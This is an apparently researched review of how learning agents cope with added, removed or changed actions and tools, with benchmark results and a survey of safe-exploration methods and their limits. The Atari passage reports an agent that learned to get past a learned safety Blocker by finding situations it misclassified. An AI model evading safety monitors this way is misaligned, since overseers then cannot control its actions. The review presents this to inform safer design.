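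The researchers tested LAICA in a maze where the agent could switch eight thrusters on or off, which gives 256 actions. They also tested it on two recommendation tasks, one with 1,498 video tutorials and the other with 1,843 software tools, using models of user behaviour built from click records. They split the actions at random into five equal batches and released one batch at a time. Over ten trials, the better variant of LAICA performed almost twice as well as both an agent that started again after each change and one that added new outputs to its old policy.

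LAICA was already ahead before the first batch of new actions arrived, so part of this lead did not come from adapting to them. The random split also made the new actions resemble the old ones. Outside a simulator, the random moves in step 2 are as hazardous as restarts, because they include the old actions that the agent has learned to avoid.

### Watching an action before using it

*Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Szot and Lim, 2020) describes an agent designed to use new actions without further training on the task. The agent learns about each action from recordings made outside the task. For a robot arm, these could be videos of it pushing boxes around a test area.

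A neural network called a hierarchical variational autoencoder compresses all the recordings of action $i$ into one vector, $c_i$. The policy then gives each available action a score $f(c_i,s)$ for the present state and chooses with probability

$$\pi(a_i|s,\mathcal{A})=\frac{e^{f(c_i,s)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f(c_j,s)}}$$

where the sum covers whatever actions are in the present set $\mathcal{A}$. The same scoring function works for four actions or four hundred, and withdrawing an action only removes one term from the sum.

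An agent trained this way can still come to rely on a few actions. Jain and colleagues therefore gave it a different random selection of actions in each training episode and added an entropy bonus. They used a second group of actions to choose settings and a third for the final test. Without the random selections, the agent scored higher in training but lower with unseen actions.

They used four environments:

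- a lava maze with 1,024 skills, each a fixed sequence of five moves
- a simulated shop with 10,000 products to recommend
- a tower-building task with 810 shapes
- CREATE, a physics puzzle with 2,111 tools for steering a ball to a goal

In the six tasks of the main comparison, the method did better with unseen actions than the alternatives. One alternative was a standard policy that replaced each action it chose with the most similar one on the new list. It did well in training but poorly in the test, because tools that behave alike in general may not be equally useful for the task. The same problem could arise when an action is withdrawn. Chandak and colleagues suggest that their method could replace a withdrawn action with the available one that has the most similar effect, but they did not test removal.

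In one CREATE task, the original policy used the new tools without further training. A policy trained from scratch on those tools took about 3 million steps to match its performance, and an ordinary policy with a new final layer took more than 1 million.

### When the new action is unlike any other

Chandak and colleagues do not expect LAICA to work when new actions are unrelated to earlier ones. The arm is a plausible example, since using it moves a crate, while all the robot's other actions move the robot itself.

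Jain and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by withholding whole classes of tools during training. Their agent trained with tools such as trampolines and cannons, then had to use fans and conveyor belts. It still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles, but the gap between training and test scores widened. In other tests, performance fell gradually as the new tools became less like the old ones. The agent failed some puzzles because it misjudged an action, such as the direction of a belt.

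The policy scores unfamiliar actions the same way as familiar ones, so the score doesn't show that an action is unfamiliar. An engineer could measure how far the new action's vector lies from every vector in training and, if that distance is unusually large, keep the action out of use until the agent has trained with it. Both methods also need someone to tell the agent that the list of actions has changed, so they don't solve the problem of unawareness.

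### Software tools without labels

A language-model agent acts by writing calls to software tools. Each call consists of a tool's name and arguments, such as a file path. The developer lists and describes the tools in the model's input, so the model can call a new tool as soon as it is listed, without needing a new output. However, the model still has to know what the tool does, and the description can be wrong or out of date.

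*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, August 2026) tests agents on tools that have no descriptions. Its simulated computer system has 28 tools, for jobs such as listing a folder or testing a network connection. Random codes replace the names of the tools, their parameters and their output fields. An agent has to learn by trial what the tools do while solving five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions for each. The researchers then added three difficulties. Between tasks, seven of the 28 names switched to other tools; 15 per cent of valid calls returned a timeout; and some tasks set a limit of ten actions once the agent had started a particular sequence.

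They ran 15 models on 20 episodes for each condition. The figures give the percentage of episodes in which the agent solved all five tasks:

| Condition | Mean of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real names | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scrambled names | 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scrambled, names switch | 23 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Scrambled, timeouts | 26 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
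| Scrambled, ten-action limit | 19 | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| All three difficulties | 3 | 0 | 20 | 25 |

Most of the fall from 93 to 3 per cent comes from scrambling the names, before anything changes. When switching names was the only difficulty, the strongest models handled it well but inefficiently.

An agent can recover with fewer calls by using what it already knows about the tools' old names. Suppose "red" reads a file, "blue" lists a folder and "green" tests a connection. After a switch, the agent calls "red" to read a file and gets a connection test. Connection tests used to be "green", so it calls "green" and gets a folder listing. Listings used to be "blue", so it calls "blue", which reads the file. Toh and colleagues call this cycle tracing. With seven names in the cycle, it takes at most six extra calls and averages 4.25 per task, because some tasks need none of the switched tools. Trying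 the other names at random takes about 14 extra calls to find one switched tool.

In the later tasks, switching names added about 19 actions per task for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21 for Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini called the next name in the chain 11.0 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent for random choice. Sonnet did so 14.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.6 per cent for random choice. More reasoning effort raised Sonnet's completion rate from 60 to 100 per cent but didn't make it trace cycles more often.

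The comparison is somewhat harsh. Neither model had identified all 28 tools before the first switch, so some chains had missing links, and real software changes rarely form neat cycles. The practical concern is the habit of trying tool after tool. This only wastes time in ScrambleToolBench, where all the tools just read information, but on a live system an unfamiliar tool might delete data.

The researchers also gave four models a persistent memory, in which they recorded what each tool did and how they had solved each task. When all three difficulties were present, the memory raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 20 to 50 per cent. But memory can also preserve errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out-of-date names slightly more often with it than without it.

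*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), used a grid game in which an agent's moves become less reliable and sensing costs more after step 100. Other conditions change every 25 steps. Four of the five models won between 22 and 50 per cent of games, depending on the size of the grid, and the fifth won almost none. Some agents kept relying on early guesses after a shift. The win rates are weak evidence of how agents handle altered actions, because the four models' successful games averaged 23 to 85 steps and most of them probably ended before step 100.

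### Tools that fail

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, August 2026) tests agents that have accurate tool descriptions but unreliable tools. It adds faults to existing tests of customer service and function calling. The agent can see six kinds of fault: timeouts, rate limits, server errors, rejected credentials, malformed responses and changed parameter formats. In the other three, the tool returns partial, outdated or false data without warning.

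About 40 per cent of calls failed, with at most five failures per episode. The researchers could separately block a tool for the whole episode. Depending on the case, the agent should therefore retry, switch to another tool, or, if no option was left, stop and report the problem. Without blocked tools, an agent that retries everything can look skilful because the fault happened to pass.

They ran seven models on ten sets of tasks, and 69 of the 70 combinations scored lower with faults, by 1.8 to 46.7 percentage points. The other scored 6 points higher, but on only 50 tasks, so the gain is within the noise, as are several of the smaller losses. Performance without faults predicted robustness poorly. On one set of retail tasks, GLM-4.7 fell from 60.5 to 29.8 per cent, while MiniMax-M2.5 fell only from 64.9 to 56.1 per cent.

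Chen and colleagues tried two repairs on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Bayesian Tool Memory adds notes to the model's input. They list substitute tools, give rules for retrying, checking and reporting, and estimate how often the agent has recovered from each fault in each tool. The other repair was reinforcement learning on tasks with faults, during which the model also had the notes. On 402 retail tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, the results were:

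| Version of Qwen3-4B | No faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| With the notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Trained, without the notes | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Trained, with the notes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Even the best version recovered less than half of the performance lost to the faults. The notes helped most with visible faults, raising the success rate from 6.2 to 31.2 per cent for server errors, but they lowered it from 33.8 to 29.2 per cent for false data. The estimates in the notes were updated after each episode using the test's result for whether the agent had succeeded, and a deployed system may not have that information.

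These experiments don't show that an agent can learn when to give up. The underlying tests give no credit for stopping, so the researchers did not score the episodes with no route left, and training gave no reward for stopping in them.

### New names, new descriptions and extra tools

A tool can keep working while the text around it changes. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) studied three such changes, which they call interface drift: adding outdated examples to a tool's description, renaming its parameters, and adding a distractor, which is another tool with a similar description.

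On 300 dialogues, changing the descriptions lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, renaming parameters lowered it by 0.7, and adding a distractor tool lowered it by 4.7. Together, the three changes lowered it by 5.0 points. The researchers conclude that a growing list of tools deserves closer monitoring than small changes in wording. That seems reasonable, but each dialogue originally came with only one tool, so the distractor introduced a choice between tools. Adding one tool to a list of fifty may matter less. The model could also read the new parameter names in its input, whereas nobody told the agents in ScrambleToolBench that names had switched.

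Their repair checks each call against the current format before running it. If the call names no tool, the model chooses again from the list. The model then receives the specific errors and writes one corrected call. This raised accuracy from 71.7 to 81.3 per cent on the dialogues and from 58.0 to 80.5 per cent on 200 function-calling tasks with heavier changes. In separate runs, simply repeating the request gave 72.7 and 61.0 per cent. Some of the gain came from correcting mistakes the model had also made before the change.

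Results varied between models. Llama-4-Scout often named no tool even when asked again, and its score rose only from 63.5 to 66.5 per cent. GPT-4o-mini lost 2.5 points to the changes, so there was little to repair. The check also lets through calls that have the right form but the wrong content. With Qwen3.5-9B, these made up 22 of the 85 wrong calls on the dialogues. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that the repair could hide an attack in which someone adds a malicious tool, and recommend checking where new tools come from.

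### A passing fault or a lasting change?

Continuing to call a tool helps when a fault is temporary but hurts when the tool has changed for good. When timeouts were the only added difficulty in ScrambleToolBench, Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately after 72 per cent of them, while GPT-OSS 20B never did and so abandoned tools that worked. But with all three difficulties present, Sonnet's calls to out-of-date names rose from 2.3 to 5.3 per task. Qwen 3.6 27B once kept calling a search tool whose name had switched, trying new search terms each time it got an empty result.

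The type of failure often helps an agent tell whether a tool has changed for good. A timeout suggests a passing fault, while an answer with unfamiliar fields, or one that belongs to another tool, suggests a lasting change. When the failure is ambiguous, the agent can count consecutive failures to estimate the probability of a lasting change. Suppose a tool normally fails on 15 per cent of calls, there is a 1 per cent chance that it has changed for good, and a changed tool always fails. The probability of a lasting change is 6 per cent after one failure, 31 per cent after two, 75 per cent after three and 95 per cent after four. This assumes that failures are independent, which they aren't during an outage, so the agent should space out its attempts.

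Retrying is safe only if doing the action twice does no harm. In Bench2Robust, a visible fault always means that the tool did nothing, but a real payment can go through even when the confirmation times out, and retrying would then make the payment twice.

### A checklist for a change of tools

1. Find out who supplied any new tool and what it can alter before the agent sees it.
2. After an addition, rerun the old tasks with the new tool on the list, and count how often the agent picks it wrongly.
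3. After a removal, retest every task that used the tool at any step. Include tasks with no substitute, and count stopping and reporting as success.
4. After an alteration, update the description and delete the agent's stored notes on that tool. Then compare results with known answers, because a valid call can still be wrong.
5. Run each test both with working tools and with deliberate faults, including false data.
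6. Let the agent probe unfamiliar tools in a copy of the system with invented data. On the live system, allow it to probe only tools that cannot change anything, with a limit on the number of calls.
7. For a physical machine, record the new action in a test area first. If its effects are unlike those of any action from training, retrain in a simulator before using it.
8. Log each tool's normal failure rate, and use it to set the number of spaced retries after which the agent treats the tool as changed.
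9. Before the agent repeats a call that sends, pays or deletes, have it check whether the first one took effect.
10. When a tool seems to have changed, run a harmless call with a known answer, and try another tool on the same network. If both fail, the connection is the likelier cause.

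## Limiting harm while an agent explores

An agent can make mistakes harmlessly in a simulator or on a copy of the system, but some equipment has no faithful copy, so the agent has to explore on the real thing. All the methods for limiting harm there require the designer to know something beforehand, and they differ mainly in what that is. Some need only a way to measure harm, while others need a safe place to start and a limit on how fast danger can increase nearby. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about how the environment works. The next section covers a proof that thorough exploration without such assumptions ends in disaster.

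### A limit on cost

The least demanding methods need a signal that shows when harm occurs and a decision about how much of it is acceptable. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ to the usual states, actions and rewards. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the agent's task is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

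For the grid robot, a fall down the stairs could have a cost of 1 and every other move a cost of 0. A limit of $d$ = 0.01 allows one fall per 100 episodes on average. Because the limit applies to an average, it does not restrict how the cost is spread across episodes. A policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of every 100 and 0 in the rest has the same expected cost as one with a cost of 1 in every episode. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) lists stricter versions, which limit the chance of a high total cost, the average cost over the worst outcomes, or the expected cost in each state separately.

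A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but it is hard to know in advance which penalty gives the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's post *Safety Gym* (2019), which accompanied the paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be the best policy despite the fine.

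The Lagrangian method adjusts the fine during training. The agent maximizes $J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)$, where $\lambda$ is the current fine, and after each batch of experience the fine changes according to

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,[J_c(\pi)-d]\bigr)$$

with $\eta$ as a step size. The fine rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose reckless driving earns 5 more reward per trip than careful driving and causes 0.2 collisions per trip, while careful driving causes none. The limit is 0.01 collisions per trip, and the fine per collision starts at 0 and is updated after each batch of 100 trips with $\eta$ = 10. Reckless driving earns more than careful driving, after fines, until the fine exceeds 5/0.2 = 25. Each reckless batch raises the fine by 10 × (0.2 − 0.01) = 1.9, so even a car that always picks the better style for the current fine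 drives recklessly for 14 batches. It has about 280 collisions in those batches, while the limit would allow 14.

The car then drives carefully, and each careful batch lowers the fine by 0.1 until it drops below 25 and another reckless batch follows. In the long run, one batch in 20 is reckless, which gives exactly the permitted average of 0.01. Raising $\eta$ to 100 shortens the initial reckless period to two batches, but one batch in 20 is still reckless later on.

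The car breaks the limit at the start because the fine rises only after collisions happen. A real agent must also cause some collisions to learn what causes them. Vignola and colleagues note that standard algorithms for constrained decision processes ensure safety only after they converge.

### What Safety Gym measured

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to compare such algorithms. Until then, researchers had mostly used their own tests, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* had only one environment for safe exploration. In Safety Gym, a simulated robot moves through clutter and incurs a cost when it runs into something. Its 18 environments combine three robots (the simple Point, the two-wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo), three tasks (Goal, Button and Push) and two levels of difficulty. The layout changes randomly every episode, so an agent can't memorize a safe route.

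Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the final policy's reward and cost, along with the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training. The cost rate includes harm done during training, which a test of the final policy misses. After 2,000 trips, the car in the example drives carefully and would pass any test of its current policy, but its cost rate is 0.14 collisions per trip, 14 times the limit.

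The researchers compared PPO and a similar algorithm, TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update. Agents without constraints often behaved unsafely even when they did the task well. Surprisingly, CPO did worse than the Lagrangian methods, which contradicted an earlier result. The methods of 2019 seemed unable to handle the hardest environments. Researchers still use these environments, and *GUARD* (2023) built a larger benchmark on them.

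Safety Gym draws its test layouts from the same distribution as its training layouts, and OpenAI named distribution shift as a problem for later work. Another objection, which applies to constraints in general, is that somebody has to write the cost function, and the agent receives no penalty for hazards that the function omits. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human judgements, as it can rewards, and that a rule against hitting people applies to any task, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

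### Blocking an action before it happens

A designer who knows which actions are dangerous can stop them before they reach the environment. Researchers call a filter that does this a shield. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, define it as a function $\mathcal{S}(s,a)$ that is 1 for a safe pair and 0 for an unsafe one. The agent then follows the policy

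$$\pi_{\mathcal S}(a|s)=\frac{\pi(a|s)\,\mathcal{S}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s)\,\mathcal{S}(s,a')}$$

and if every action in a state is unsafe, a default policy takes over. For the ε-greedy robot at its starting cell, a correct shield reduces the chance of "left" from 2.5 per cent to zero and raises the other chances slightly. The robot can try "up" as often as it likes without ever falling.

The designer can compute the shield from a model. According to Shperberg and colleagues, Alshiekh and others built one in 2018 from a safety rule supplied in advance, and a later method runs an emulator a limited number of steps ahead and checks for violations. If the limit is too short, the shield can detect a danger too late to avoid it. For example, if a slippery ramp begins three cells before the stairs and the robot can't stop on it, a shield that checks two moves ahead allows the step onto the ramp.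 By the time the stairs are within its range, no move prevents the fall.

Shperberg and colleagues also show how to build a shield without a model. Their algorithm, ShieldPPO, records every catastrophic pair in a table and never allows it again. The robot then falls only once, rather than once in every 40 visits, and a fleet of robots that share the table falls only once in total. In a small test domain, ShieldPPO took fewer catastrophic actions and earned more reward than PPO and several safe-learning methods.

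The table treats every pair it does not contain as safe, so it can't prevent the first mistake. It also works only when exactly the same state recurs, and something has to tell the agent which action caused the accident. On the ramp, that action is the first step rather than the last.

### A person who blocks and a network that copies

A person can often recognize a dangerous action in time to stop it, even when nobody can write down what makes it dangerous. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues used this ability to train agents on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of the slowed-down game, blocked catastrophic actions and substituted safe ones. The agent also received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent at full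 speed for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. A last-moment correction can avert all of these. Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker supervised them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well.

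For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received a large penalty for a catastrophe but were free to cause one, and these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the reason seems to be forgetting. The supervised agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes after it had mastered the game, and its probability of choosing the bad action drifted between one in a billion and 30 per cent. Removing the randomness from its choices did not help while it kept learning, but the attempts stopped when the researchers switched off both learning and randomness. A network that avoids a mistake gets no fresh examples of it, so it can gradually lose what it learned about the action. The same thing could plausibly happen under a Lagrangian penalty, however large.

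The method fell short in Road Runner. Supervision reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still leaves about 100 deaths per million frames. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level, where points are easier to earn, so the agent could score more by getting past the Blocker. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare for the first 16 million frames of training. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to a corner and wait there for its pursuer, and the Blocker did not detect the danger because that position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. More labels might have helped further, but an agent that keeps trying new behaviour is in effect searching for situations that the Blocker misclassifies.

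The labelling effort is the other difficulty. The time a person must spend is

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per frame, $\rho$ the number of frames for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The ratio of 166 was so low only because a beginner often makes the mistake. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, the ratio rose to about 100,000. Starting from such an agent, the same 120 examples would take about 110 days of watching.

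The Blocker therefore takes more human time to train when the agent is more careful. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year of human time. Newer image models would probably need fewer than 120 examples, but that reduces only one of the three factors. The researchers suggested sending the agent to look for catastrophes early, under supervision, or calling the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar region.

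### Trying only what the evidence certifies

Saunders and colleagues noted that chemists avoid some substances to which nobody has ever been exposed, because they can predict the effect. An agent with a model of its surroundings can do something similar if it also keeps track of how uncertain the model is. It tries an action only if

$$m-\beta\sigma\ge h$$

where $m$ is the estimated safety of the action, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that estimate, $\beta$ the number of deviations the designer subtracts for caution, and $h$ the threshold.

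Suppose the designer subtracts two standard deviations from each action's estimated safety, and the agent refuses any action whose resulting pessimistic estimate is below 0.3. An action with an estimated safety of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a pessimistic estimate of 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. The agent refuses it, even though the action has a 93 per cent chance of being safe enough if the error follows a bell curve. An action with an estimate of 0.4 and a standard deviation of only 0.04 scores 0.32 and passes.

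The refused action can pass later, without anyone trying it, if trials of similar actions reduce its deviation to 0.15. This depends on smoothness, meaning that similar actions or neighbouring places are about equally safe. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, build a full procedure on this idea. Their method starts from at least one control setting that the designer knows to be safe. It then repeats these steps:

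1. For every setting, estimate the probability that the system stays in the safe region and the probability that it ends where someone can reset it.
2. Keep only the settings for which the pessimistic estimates of both probabilities clear their thresholds.
3. Among these, try the setting about which the model is most uncertain, and update the estimates.
4. Stop when the greatest remaining uncertainty is below a chosen level.

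The designer has to supply upper bounds on how irregular the safety and reset probabilities are, and these bounds determine $\beta$. Exploration is slow if the bounds are too high, but if they are too low, the certificates are worthless and the agent may get no warning. The need to reset is also a restriction. In a batch chemical reactor, for example, resetting may be possible only early on, before irreversible reactions occur.

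Some safe actions stay out of reach however long the agent explores. Suppose a motor runs safely at speeds from 0 to 30 and from 60 to 80, but shakes itself apart in between. An agent that starts at 0 certifies slightly higher speeds step by step until it approaches 30. It can't cross the dangerous gap in certified steps, and nothing it learns below the gap certifies a speed of 70. Vignola and colleagues therefore guarantee a policy that is near-optimal only among those the agent can reach from its starting set by gradual, safe changes. Reducing the safety margin sometimes connects two safe regions, but not when the actions between them are dangerous.

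Many methods for physical spaces also require that the agent can return from any place it enters. Ray and colleagues object that a general rule against irreversible steps excludes good steps as well as bad ones. A robot following such a rule would never go through a one-way door, even to reach its charger.

### Falling back on a safe policy

Designers often have a policy that is safe but not very good, for example from a simulator or from recorded data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy as a fallback. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent follow a separate exploring policy and tracks the cost the agent has incurred in the episode. Before each action, SOOPER adds to this the predicted cost of taking the action and then handing control to the fallback policy. If the total would reach the budget $d$, the fallback policy takes over immediately.

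The prediction is pessimistic because it adds a penalty for every step where the model is uncertain. With a budget of 10, a cost so far of 4 and a predicted further cost of 5, the total is 9 (ignoring discounting), so the agent may go ahead. If uncertainty about the action adds another 2, the total rises to 11 and the fallback takes over.

The agent does its riskier practice inside the learned model. There, an episode ends whenever the fallback would have taken over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely earn more on its own. An intrinsic reward for uncertain states leads it to collect data that widens the range of behaviour it can certify as safe.

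Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the total reward lost over $N$ episodes by $\sqrt{N}$ times a term for how much there is to learn. If that term stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the bound on the average loss. The proof assumes that:

- random disturbances follow a bell curve
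- the designer knows how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs can change
- the true dynamics always lie within the model's stated range
- the fallback policy is safe under every model that fits the initial knowledge

SOOPER met the safety constraint throughout learning in all five simulated tasks, where the fallback policies had trained under dynamics that differed from those of the test. The researchers also ran it at 60 control steps per second on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five runs, the car met the safety constraint throughout and ended with about twice the reward of its fallback policy.

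This is encouraging evidence from real hardware, but the theorem doesn't fully cover the experiments. They estimate uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble, and nothing guarantees that the truth lies within that range. The limit is on expected cost, so a single run can still exceed it.

### Checking a policy against many models

SOOPER's charge for uncertainty can make it more cautious than necessary. Vignola and colleagues instead draw $M$ complete models of how the environment might work. Their algorithm, SBSRL, allows a policy only if its expected cost is acceptable in every one:

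$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\qquad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M$$

where $f^m$ is a sampled model and $\Delta$ a margin for the gap between the best sample and reality. Suppose the limit is 1 and five models predict costs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 2.1. The average is 0.7, so a rule based on the average would allow the policy. SBSRL rejects it because of the fifth model.

The algorithm also requires each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding policy already does, the agent does no extra exploration. Exploration stops when no safe policy can meet the requirement, because little uncertainty then remains among the safe policies.

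The expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 90 per cent when $\delta$ = 0.05. This guarantee requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the truth. If a single sample has a probability $p$ of being close enough, the required number is $\ln\delta/\ln(1-p)$, or about 300 for $p$ = 1 per cent and the same $\delta$. But in the paper's bound, $p$ is multiplied by the same factor for each dimension of the state, so four dimensions at 1 per cent each require about 300 million samples. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer samples work in practice, which is probably true, but the guarantee doesn't hold with fewer.

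SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout learning in all five runs of each of two simulated tasks, which were swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. On a race car like the one above, SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed safe over three runs, while a version that used the average cost estimate had higher costs.

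### Cheaper certificates

Many certified methods estimate safety with Gaussian processes, a statistical technique whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times as much data takes about 1,000 times as long, which is a problem for something like a planetary rover. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only a few stored sums, so an update takes the same time however much data there is.

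The CoLSAFE-MDP algorithm keeps a pessimistic set of places that are very probably safe and an optimistic set of places that might be. It adds a place to the pessimistic set only if the agent can reach it from that set and return. The algorithm can infer that a place the agent has never visited is safe from its estimate for a nearby place. For example, if the safety threshold is 0.3 and safety changes by at most 0.08 per step, a pessimistic estimate of 0.5 at one place is enough to infer that places up to two steps away are safe, because 0.5 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.34. The agent goes to the most uncertain place on the edge of the pessimistic set, takes a measurement, and repeats. Once the uncertainty is low enough, it starts to pursue reward inside the set.

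With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the agent visits is safe, which is a stricter guarantee than a limit on average harm. It requires the designer to know exactly where each action leads, how fast safety can change from place to place, and at least one safe starting place. The averaging also limits how precise the safety estimates can be. In the paper's 20 by 20 test grid, the settings give a margin of error of about 0.14 after ten measurements near a cell and 0.10 after a hundred, but it never falls below 0.08. Cells only slightly above the threshold may therefore stay uncertified.

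Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. Its exploration phase took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for a method based on Gaussian processes. It entered no unsafe cells and the other method entered one, a difference too small to rank them on safety. The paper also reports that the algorithm certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the other method, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, and the paper describes about 1,333 of them as safe. The count may refer to something other than distinct cells, or it may be a mistake, so it only weakly supports the claim of nearly three times as many safe states. The speed advantage is more convincing because it follows from the algorithm's design, although the algorithm needs more steps in the environment.

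### When the environment changes or an action is missing

**Cost limits.** Suppose the roads ice over, so that careful driving now causes 0.1 collisions per trip. Under the Lagrangian method, the penalty rises with the cost, but the car exceeds its limit until it has learned to drive more slowly. The method guarantees the limit only after convergence, so the guarantee doesn't hold until the agent converges again. Adding an action has a similar effect while the agent learns the action's cost. If the new action does a kind of harm that the cost function leaves out, the penalty never rises in response. For example, if a robot's cost function counts only falls, the robot can knock over shelves with its new arm without penalty.

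A shield's safety guarantee holds only while its model is correct. If someone opened a stairwell yesterday, a shield computed from an older map will still allow the robot to move into it. The shield also has no entry for an action missing from the model, so the software needs a default rule. Blocking unknown actions preserves the guarantee but makes a newly added arm useless until someone extends the model. Allowing them gives up the guarantee, and ShieldPPO's table allows every state-action pair it has not recorded. The Blocker from the Atari experiments had no formal guarantee, and its record of zero catastrophes is weak evidence that it would work on scenes or actions unlike its training examples. A missing action can also make a shield too cautious. It may find no safe move and hand over to the default policy when an unlisted brake would have stopped the robot.

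When the environment changes, the main problem for certified methods is old evidence. Suppose 100 measurements at one spot average 0.6, with a margin of 0.1 and a safety threshold of 0.3. Then someone polishes the floor, and the true safety drops to 0.1. The guarantee no longer holds, but after ten new measurements the overall average is still 0.55. Worse, all three of the 2026 algorithms, as their papers define them, keep only the values or models that fit every range so far. This is valid if the environment never changes, but it means that CoLSAFE-MDP's pessimistic estimate of 0.5 can't fall. It takes 67 new measurements before the new range lies wholly below the old one and no value fits both.

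SOOPER also depends on its fallback policy. If a brake wears out, or an engineer removes an action that the fallback uses, the handover may itself be dangerous, in which case the guarantee for every episode no longer holds. The tests with mismatched dynamics don't cover this, because the mismatch was present from the start and the fallback policies were trained to allow for it. In SBSRL, such a change may leave no sample close to reality, and then agreement among the samples is not evidence of safety.

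An agent never tries an action missing from its certified model, so the action can't cause harm through exploration, but the agent can't benefit from it either. When engineers add such an action, they need a new safe starting point for it, because smoothness between a rover's moves can't be used to predict whether using an arm is safe. For CoLSAFE-MDP, a missing transition is more dangerous than a missing action. If a gust pushes the rover in a way that its list of transitions leaves out, the rover can end up in a place that nobody has certified, perhaps with no safe way back.

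### Which method to use and what to monitor

The choice depends on what the designer knows and whether a single accident is acceptable:

| What the designer has | Method to try first | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of harm, where small accidents are acceptable | A cost limit with the Lagrangian method | The cost rate over all of training is above the limit; the fine keeps rising or swings widely |
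| A clear rule for danger and a reliable model | A shield computed from the model | Accidents follow allowed actions; the default policy takes over more often |
| A person who can see danger coming, and an agent that still makes the mistake often | Human blocking, then a trained Blocker | Reward jumps late in training; the person and the Blocker disagree on recent frames |
| A safe but mediocre policy | SOOPER | The fallback takes over more often late in training; outcomes fall outside the predicted range |
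| A bound on the model's error and at least one safe policy | SBSRL | Real costs exceed the highest prediction of any sample |
| An exact map of moves, a safe start, a known limit on how fast safety changes, and little computing power | CoLSAFE-MDP | New measurements fall outside the old range; the safe set stops growing early |

Combining a shield against the few obvious disasters with a cost limit for everyday damage is probably a sensible start for many machines. The shield should stay on after training, because the Pong agent kept attempting actions it had once learned to avoid.

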